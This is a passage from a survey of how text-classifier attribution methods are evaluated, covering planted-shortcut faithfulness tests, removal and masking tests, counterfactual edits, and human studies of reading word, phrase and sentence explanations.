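5. Rank the tokens in these texts by attribution and see whether the markers come first.

In step 4, the classifiers trained with markers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, and those trained without them were 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing. This shows that the first group had learned the rule.

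Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token version, one marker determines the label. In the token-in-context version, a marker determines the label only if another marker is also present. In the ordered-pair version, the label depends on whether marker A comes before or after marker B. They also put lone markers into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier had to learn the combinations.

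The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that are markers, using the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
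| BERT, integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME found nearly all the single markers but missed many in the two-token shortcuts, so a method that finds single tokens may still miss combinations. The gradient norm worked very well for BERT and poorly for the LSTM. The BERT result is better evidence for using the norm than Zaman and Belinkov's comparisons with translations and human highlights, because here the researchers knew which tokens the classifier used. But each classifier was trained only once.

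Finding both markers is also easier than expressing the rule that connects them. Suppose a text contains A and then B, and the score is 1. Four different rules give the two markers the same Shapley values:

| Rule | A alone | B alone | A then B | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marker adds ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Either marker is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
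| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Both are necessary, with A first | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |

Single-token scores can fully describe a single-token shortcut. When the shortcut is a token in context, they can highlight both tokens, but an interaction score is needed to show that the effect of each depends on the other. For an ordered pair, an interaction score isn't enough, because removing units never changes the order of those that remain. Testing whether order matters requires a text with the two markers swapped.

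Some real shortcuts are easier to show with larger units. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT learned to classify film reviews by ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignored the rest of the text. A phrase explanation could show the rating as one unit. The planted markers, however, could be up to 50 tokens apart, so a phrase containing both might also include many irrelevant words. Bastings and colleagues did not test methods designed to detect interactions.

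Their second measure could extend the test to units of any size. It counts how far down the ranking a reader must go to see all the markers. For the LSTM on online comments with the token-in-context shortcut, a reader using the gradient norm had to go through 26 tokens on average. If both markers were in one 20-word sentence, a sentence explanation that ranked it first would show them after 20 words. Counting words would penalise a sentence for its length but still reward it for keeping related words together.

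A planted marker is more clear-cut than most evidence in real text, so success in this test may not carry over to ordinary classification. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the opposite set-up, with models that should not have learned to associate labels with particular words or positions. If an attribution method still favours certain words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method. Each test's definitions of its measures are worth checking. For example, that paper describes "sufficiency" as the change after removing the top token, which most papers call comprehensiveness.

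### The out-of-distribution objection

Removal tests give the classifier texts unlike those it was trained on, so if the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing information or the strangeness of the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trace the usual form of this objection to a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They do not find it convincing for a single trained model, since removing the words did change that model's prediction.

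Hase and colleagues base their own objection on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every result depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the classification data. That prediction depends heavily on the pretrained weights and the random seed, so the explanation does too. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned and argue that faithfulness scores computed from masked texts have the same fault.

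They compared five ways of removing tokens by deleting 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measuring accuracy. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them worked best. For BERT on short film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.5 points compared with using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

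Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the texts are further from the training distribution. This is less convincing when the gaps are filled with new words. Replacing "bad" with "good" can produce a natural review with the opposite meaning, so a correct classification of the new text would count as an error.

The objection also affects comparisons between units. The earlier measurements showed that removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing words. A word explanation may therefore score high on comprehensiveness partly because removing words leaves ungrammatical text. Sufficiency tests disrupt the text more because they keep only a small part of it. In Sun and colleagues' study, a few scattered tokens among masks may have been less like the classifiers' training text than two unbroken spans were, which could help explain why span pairs did better on sufficiency.

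### Training classifiers on partial text

One way to answer the objection is to train the classifier on texts with missing tokens. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random, with the original label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points.

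The faithfulness scores changed a great deal. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, and it also fell on the four other datasets in their main results. The ranking of methods could also change. On SNLI with the ordinary classifier, LIME had a sufficiency score of 20.0, worse than the 11.9 of Anchors, which looks for a set of words that keeps the label stable. With the classifier trained on partial text, LIME did better than Anchors, scoring 27.1 against 31.0.

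Hase and colleagues suggest that strange texts make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. If so, small units would benefit more, because they offer many more sets to try. None of these studies tested this directly, but the possibility is another reason to interpret a lead for tokens cautiously.

The new training also produces a different classifier. Because it is trained to predict the original label even when the words that justify that label are missing, it may learn to rely on weaker clues elsewhere in the text. Its explanations would then describe this reliance rather than the behaviour of a classifier already in use.

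Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a similar method called masked fine-tuning. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent. To test faithfulness, they masked the most important tokens in steps and recalculated the attributions after each step, which matters when a text repeats its evidence. An explanation counts as faithful if masking these tokens lowers performance more than masking random ones.

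Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test for unusual values inside the network on the masked texts, though passing a test that can detect problems doesn't prove that there are none. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, explanations that used masking were generally more faithful than gradient explanations. Masked fine-tuning is meant to replace an older approach, which removes the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and trains a new classifier on the result. Madsen and colleagues object that the older approach takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct labels and measures a different model from the one being explained.

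Random masking of single tokens doesn't fully prepare a classifier for the removal of larger units, because it almost never removes one whole sentence and leaves the others intact. Someone comparing words with sentences could mask both kinds of unit during training, then run the statistical test separately for each.

Steerling-8B was trained on masked text from the start, so Madsen and colleagues (2026) describe masked tokens as in-distribution by construction. Masking single tokens doesn't show whether text with whole sentences missing is also in-distribution.

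### Natural edits and language models as classifiers

Instead of preparing the classifier for damaged text, a test can replace the important words with natural alternatives. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried this with Gemma-2b, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. One version was fine-tuned for each classification task. The other was a general instruction-tuned model that classified texts from a prompt. Their test works as follows:

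1. Mask the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest attributions.
2. Have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label.
3. Run the classifier on the edited text.
4. If the label hasn't changed, mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to a limit of 50 per cent.

An attribution method does well if the label changes after few edits. To check how natural the edited texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the likelihood each classifier assigned to them. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less likely than 99 per cent of the original texts. The table gives the share of short film reviews that were out-of-distribution, with ranges across three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editors.

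| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention blocked | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Removal was therefore much more disruptive for the prompted model, which fits Delaunay's results for placeholders in newer models. The fine-tuned model's low rates are harder to interpret because, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note, fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual wording. This model may simply have been worse at recognising damaged text.

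Deletion also affected the attribution methods unequally. With the prompted model, 19.9 per cent of texts crossed the threshold when a gradient norm chose the words, compared with 81.4 per cent when Kernel SHAP chose them. The same percentages of tokens were deleted for both methods, so deleting equal amounts of text doesn't ensure equal damage. A comparison of words with sentences should report how natural the altered texts are for each kind of unit.

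The same concern applies to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. If comprehensiveness changes after pruning, the explanations may have become more or less faithful, or the pruned model may respond differently to missing tokens. Testing both the original and pruned models with randomly removed tokens would help separate these possibilities.

In the editing test, selecting tokens by gradient norm and using one of the editors changed the fine-tuned model's label for short reviews after an average of 33.5 per cent of tokens were masked. Random selection needed 44.6 per cent. Kernel SHAP (44.1) and integrated gradients (45.7) did about as well as random selection, but integrated gradients used only five steps, far fewer than its inventors recommend. For the prompted model, no method consistently beat random selection on news articles. Texts whose labels never changed counted as 50 per cent, which narrows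 the differences between methods.

As with antonyms, the new words have their own effect, so an editor can change the label by writing "terrible" into a gap even if the original word hardly mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. The problem is worse for larger units, because a gap of 20 consecutive words has room for a new sentence with the opposite opinion, while 20 scattered gaps limit what the editor can write. To compare words with sentences fairly, the test would need to subtract the result for random gaps of the same shape and total length.

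## How readers understand explanations made of different units

Studies with readers measure at least three different things. Some measure how important people think each part of a display is, for example by having them rate how much a coloured word mattered to the classifier. Others test whether people can predict the classifier's output, which is called simulatability, or whether they do a task better, such as labelling reviews or picking the better of two classifiers. These results can differ, since a reader who sees "unwatchable" in dark red may correctly conclude that it mattered most and still have no idea what the classifier would do with "hard to watch". Many studies also collect opinions about how clear or helpful an explanation seems, and these need not agree with the other measures.

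### Colour and perceived importance

Most displays colour each word according to its attribution. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people perceive the importance that the colour represents. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English online reviews, none longer than 11 tokens. Every word was highlighted in a shade of red, and the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades came from random numbers instead of a classifier, so long words were no darker on average than short ones, and any higher ratings for long words had to come from how people read the display.

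Schuff and colleagues analysed the 7,500 ratings with a generalised additive mixed model. In simplified form, it assumes that each rating reflects a hidden score:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_{\text{reader}}$$

Each $f$ is a smooth curve fitted to the ratings, and $b_{\text{reader}}$ allows for people who give high or low ratings throughout. Fitted thresholds divide the hidden score into the seven possible ratings. If readers responded only to the shade, all the other curves would be flat. Five of them were not:

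| Property | F statistic | Effect on perceived importance |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of the word | 728.9 | higher for darker shades |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | 4.4 | lower when other words were darker |
| Word length | 4.2 | rose up to about eight letters, then fell |
| Position in the experiment | 2.1 | rose from the first sentence to the last |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | lower in longer sentences |
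| Sentiment of the word | 1.6 | higher for strongly positive or negative words |

Schuff and colleagues do not report the effects in rating points, and the F statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. But the curve for shade covers by far the widest range, so the distortions are small compared with the difference between pale and dark red. The distortions matter mainly when a reader compares words of similar shades.

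Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seem more important because they have a larger coloured area, but this doesn't explain why ratings fell again beyond eight letters. The effect of sentiment suggests that readers partly report what they themselves would find important. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop should matter. Another worker saw the phrase "took care of it", with "it" in dark red, and considered "it" meaningless outside the phrase. But the spaces between the words had no colour, so the worker concluded that the model scored "it" by itself, and rated it 7. Readers can therefore infer, rightly or wrongly, which units the classifier used from the colour of the spaces.

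In a second experiment, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences and believed that the model was checking facts. Word length, sentence length and position in the experiment again affected the ratings, but the rank of the shade did not. Capitalization raised the ratings, which matters more in German because all nouns are capitalized. A third experiment used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model, with 60 new participants. Word length, the rank of the shade and word frequency had significant effects, though word frequency had none in the other two experiments. Word length was the only distortion that appeared in all three.

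### Two attempts at a correction

The third experiment also compared the usual colours with two other displays. Each participant saw 50 sentences with each.

One display adjusted its colours in advance to offset readers' errors. A program used the curves from the first experiment to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words in small steps until the predicted error shrank. In the sentence "Great people!", this removed 94.9 per cent of the predicted bias. With real readers, the correction eliminated the drift in ratings during the experiment, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way. The corrected colours also no longer match the computed attributions, so anyone who reads exact values from the display will get them wrong.

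The other display put bars of equal width above the words, with the top and bottom of the drawing area marking 1 and 0. This made the curve for word length almost perfectly flat. Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to stop readers from judging words relative to one another as well, but the rank of the shade still mattered, as did most of the other properties.

These results suggest a problem with displays that mix units of different sizes. In the film review, "is unwatchable" would have a much larger coloured area than "but" even if both had the same attribution. Equal bars might avoid this, but Schuff and colleagues tested only single words.

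### The influence of neighbouring words

Word displays present each attribution as if readers could interpret it on its own. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same kind of rating task and 150 sentences from English Wikipedia. They told participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. In one experiment, 64 people saw random shading, and in the other, 36 people saw shading based on SHAP values from a BART model.

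Jacovi and colleagues wanted to know whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" looks, and whether an unrelated neighbour has the same effect. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they met two conditions:

1. A parser put the two words in the same smallest constituent.
2. The words were among the most strongly associated 12.5 per cent of pairs, judging by how often they occurred together in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences.

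"Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" are typical phrases by this definition. The parser's condition excludes pairs such as "is a", whose words often occur together without forming a unit.

The shade of one word can change how important readers rate the word next to it. Suppose "York" has a medium shade and "New" a dark one. The effect is called assimilation if the dark neighbour makes "York" seem more important, and contrast if "York" looks pale by comparison and so seems less important. With a pale neighbour, assimilation lowers the rating and contrast raises it.

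| Neighbour | Random shades | SHAP shades |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation at medium shades (p = 0.038) | not significant (p = 0.49) |
| Left, no phrase | contrast (p = 0.002) | not significant (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | not significant (p = 0.58) | assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
| Right, no phrase | contrast (p = 0.049) | not significant (p = 0.06) |

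Jacovi and colleagues emphasise that in both experiments, left and right neighbours had different effects, and it mattered whether the two words formed a phrase. But none of the four effects was significant in both experiments, and the side on which a phrase neighbour mattered was reversed. They suggest that this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, while the random values did not. The smaller number of raters could also explain some of the missing effects. With four tests in each experiment, a strict significance threshold would be 0.0125, and only the results with p-values of 0.002 and 0.01 would pass it. The evidence that neighbours matter is therefore fairly good, but it is too early to predict from it how the shade of "New" changes a reader's view of "York".

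The experiments also replicated some of the earlier findings. Word length and position in the experiment affected the ratings with both random and SHAP shades. The paper's main text reports the same for capital letters, but its appendix shows an effect only for random shades (p = 0.042, against 0.71 for SHAP).

Distortions may be more serious with real attributions than with random ones. With random shades, the F statistic for a word's own shade was about 35 times that for word length (581 against 16.4). With SHAP shades, it was only about four times as large (18.9 against 4.4). This is likely because real explanations give most words a small attribution, so readers must tell apart many similar pale shades.

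Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep showing importance word by word. Colouring "New York" as one unit would remove the influence of "New" on "York", but neighbouring words could still influence the phrase. No participant in either experiment saw a phrase coloured as one unit.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Reading a display correctly is useful only if it helps people understand the classifier. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used short excerpts from film reviews, and their main classifier was an LSTM network with 81 per cent accuracy.

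In their version of forward simulation, students studied 16 reviews with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new reviews. They then studied the same 16 reviews with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new reviews again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. In a second test, counterfactual simulation, students saw a review and the classifier's prediction, then predicted the classifier's output for a version of the review with some words changed. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

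Half of the test predictions were wrong, so a student who just judged each review correctly would match the classifier only half the time. Earlier studies often lacked this control, and so did the crowd test of HEDGE.

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the text classifier's output 62.7 per cent of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, with the two tests combined, and how highly they rated each kind of explanation.

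| Method | Units the students saw | Change in accuracy, points | Rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | five words with weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | a rule made of single tokens | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | a similar review, with up to six token scores | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | word changes that lead to another label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | a combination of all four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 |

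None of these changes was significant. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a gain of ten points from LIME or a loss of eight. Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032) when Hase and Bansal pooled the film reviews with a set of census records. But they ran ten such tests, and if no explanation had any effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 40 per cent. Prototype is also a separate network that classifies a text by its similarity to stored examples. Students who saw its explanations were predicting the outputs of a different model, so the result can't show that a whole review is a better unit than a word.

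One of their examples shows what single-word units can leave out. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Changing several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", made the label negative. Anchor's entire explanation was the word "bittersweet", which means only that the label tends to stay positive while that word is present. Readers can't use it to predict the label of a text without that word. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave them weights too small for readers to expect a new label. Only seven of 13 answers were correct with explanations.

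Students' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. LIME had the highest average rating on text but almost no measured benefit. In the counterfactual test, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This doesn't rule out a weak connection, but it is a reason to be careful with studies based only on which explanations people like.

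Testing people takes time, so some researchers train a model to stand in for them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a model that ranked LIME, Anchor and no explanation in the same order as Hase and Bansal's students did on the census records, although it was more accurate than the students in all three cases.

### The same scores as words and as n-grams

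To test whether the unit itself matters, a study has to keep the attributions the same and change only how it groups them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) did this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* with two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. Both pass scores backwards through the network to score each word, but DeepLIFT measures everything against a baseline input. They showed people either the top three words or the top three n-grams of two to four words, ranked by the sum of their word scores. They also included random words and random n-grams.

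The classifiers were small convolutional networks. One sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. The study had 367 crowd workers for the reviews and 121 university graduates and postgraduate students for the abstracts.

In one task, participants saw only the three fragments and had to guess the category of the text. They scored 1 for confidently naming the category that the classifier had predicted, 0.5 for naming it without confidence, -1 or -0.5 for naming a different category with or without confidence, and 0 for no preference. Another task used texts that the classifier was unsure about. Participants saw its probabilities and fragments for and against the predicted category, and had to find the correct category. Each cell gives the average score with words, then with n-grams.

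| Task and scores | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the prediction, random | 0.06, 0.12 | 0.07, 0.29 |
| Guess the prediction, LRP | 0.13, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.44 |
| Guess the prediction, DeepLIFT | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.38 |
| Find the correct category, random | 0.05, −0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Find the correct category, LRP | −0.02, 0.08 | −0.06, 0.17 |
| Find the correct category, DeepLIFT | −0.03, 0.05 | −0.08, 0.02 |

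N-grams always did better than words when the fragments came from LRP or DeepLIFT. But in the guessing task, much of the gain may come from showing more text, since three n-grams contain 6 to 12 words. On the abstracts, switching to n-grams raised the score by 0.22 for random fragments, more than for LRP (0.18) or DeepLIFT (0.12).

The other task is better evidence that the larger unit helps. Random n-grams were about as useless as random words, while n-grams from LRP and DeepLIFT improved the scores by 0.08 to 0.23. The scores were still low, and when the classifier was wrong, participants followed it more often than they corrected it, whatever the unit.

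The method mattered more than the unit. LIME showed only single words but still did best in the guessing task, scoring 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts. This may be because LIME finds words whose absence lowers the probability of the predicted category, and those words tend to be typical of that category. LRP and DeepLIFT often selected words such as "are" or "not", which mean little without their neighbours, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the context of important words when using these two methods. LIME lost its advantage when the classifier was unsure, because it found good single words both for and against the predicted category, which left participants undecided.

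A third task asked people to choose the better of two classifiers from their highlights. On reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. Some participants said they had marked a classifier down for oddly cut highlights, such as one near "greedy algorithm. In this paper, we". They also tended to prefer the classifier with more highlights when the highlights were similar in quality. A reader may therefore judge a classifier by how a program cut up its explanation.

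A further limitation of tests that show only fragments is that they partly measure plausibility, since an explanation scores well if its fragments suggest the right label to a person. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) describes a similar test, in which workers label a text from its most important words alone. The earlier crowd study, which left the whole text visible, found no significant difference in accuracy between highlighted words and highlighted sentences.

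### Letting readers choose the units

CafGa, the tool that Boyle and colleagues built, avoids a fixed choice by letting users group the words themselves. It works as follows:

1. The user writes a prompt and a rule that turns the model's answer into yes or no, such as whether the answer contains "no".
2. The user divides the text into units of any size, which cannot overlap.
3. The program runs Kernel SHAP with these units and colours the text.
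4. It then removes the units from the highest attribution to the lowest and plots how the output changes. A second curve starts with an empty text and adds them back in the same order.
5. The user can change the units and try again.

The horizontal axis of the curves shows the percentage of words removed or added, not the percentage of units, so that longer units don't gain an advantage.

Ten people with no experience of attribution methods tried the tool. Six had worked with machine learning and four had not. Each made explanations for five kinds of task, from classifying Yelp reviews to answering questions about long articles, and then filled in a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced group gave the tool 5.0 for ease of use and the novices gave it 3.0, but the novices rated it slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8). Hase and Bansal's results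 give reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of understanding.

In the second part of the study, four machine-learning experts compared explanations of the same output side by side and chose the most helpful. They preferred the ones with user-made units 64 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for MExGen, which splits the highest-scoring passages automatically, and 8 per cent for PartitionSHAP, another automatic method. The percentages for the five tasks are consistent with 36 choices in total, 23 of them for user-made units. On the Yelp reviews, the study's only ordinary text classification task, the share was 67 per cent, which could mean as few as four choices out of six. The lead was largest on questions that require combining several facts. Boyle and colleagues think people divided the text for these questions more sensibly than the programs did.

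The experts did not have to predict an answer, and they may have preferred these units because they looked natural, whether or not they showed more about the model. Users could also keep regrouping words until the explanation matched what they already believed. Boyle and colleagues include the removal curves partly to guard against this, but acknowledge that the check is somewhat circular, since Kernel SHAP also works by removing units. Trying many groupings and keeping the one with the best curve would make the result look better than it is. A user could reduce this problem by choosing units on one set of texts and checking similar units on another.

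### Written reasons in place of highlighted words

Some recent explanations give reasons in ordinary language instead of using pieces of the text as units. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared such explanations with highlighted words for the detection of fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. The interviewees mentioned cues such as excessive detail, repeated recommendations, contradictions and a lack of balance between praise and criticism. The researchers then prompted a large language model with these cues to write explanations. In the main study, 166 participants rated these explanations and a display of words highlighted by LRP.

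One review called the same product a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The written explanation stated this contradiction. Highlighted words can't express it because it depends on how two distant sentences relate. If "daughter" and "son" were coloured, the reader would still have to work out the connection.

Naveed and colleagues report that participants rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. Correlations among the five ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, so participants seem to have made much the same overall judgment each time, and the five advantages are probably not separate findings.

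It is also unclear whether the written explanations describe the classifier. The prompt told the language model to read the review, decide for itself whether it was fake and give reasons based on the cues. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" version. The reasons therefore did not come from the attributions of the classifier that produced the highlighted words, and that classifier may have used none of these cues. Naveed and colleagues say they were comparing how well each format suits readers, not its technical accuracy. Their results are good evidence that people like reasons of this size and kind. A fair test of the unit would first have to check that the classifier responds to contradictions, for example by removing one of the two presents from the review.

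### Languages, experts and long documents

Apart from the 25 German speakers, all these readers worked with English text. None of the studies asked Turkish readers how they understand a single colour on a word like "gelmeyecekti", which contains a verb and its negation. German compounds raise a similar question, since one long coloured word can correspond to an English phrase. Poché and colleagues prefer words to subwords, which is plausible, but the studies did not show readers any subwords.

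The participants in these studies were mostly crowd workers and students. The "experts" in Boyle and colleagues' study knew machine learning, not the subject of the texts. None of the studies tested, for example, whether doctors read a blood pressure of "68/40" as one unit.

The experiments on perceived importance used single sentences, and Hase and Bansal used short excerpts. Colours may work differently over several pages, where readers can't compare all the shades at once and may skip any text with pale shading. Boyle and colleagues included long articles but measured only preferences.

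A direct test would explain one classifier's predictions in words, phrases and sentences, show the same number of words in each condition, and include random units of each size. Readers would then predict the classifier's output for new texts, half of which it misclassifies. The test would need to be much larger than existing studies. Hase and Bansal's margin of error for Prototype on text was 9.7 points with 223 responses. Reducing it to three points would take about 2,300 responses for each kind of unit, from more readers and on more texts.
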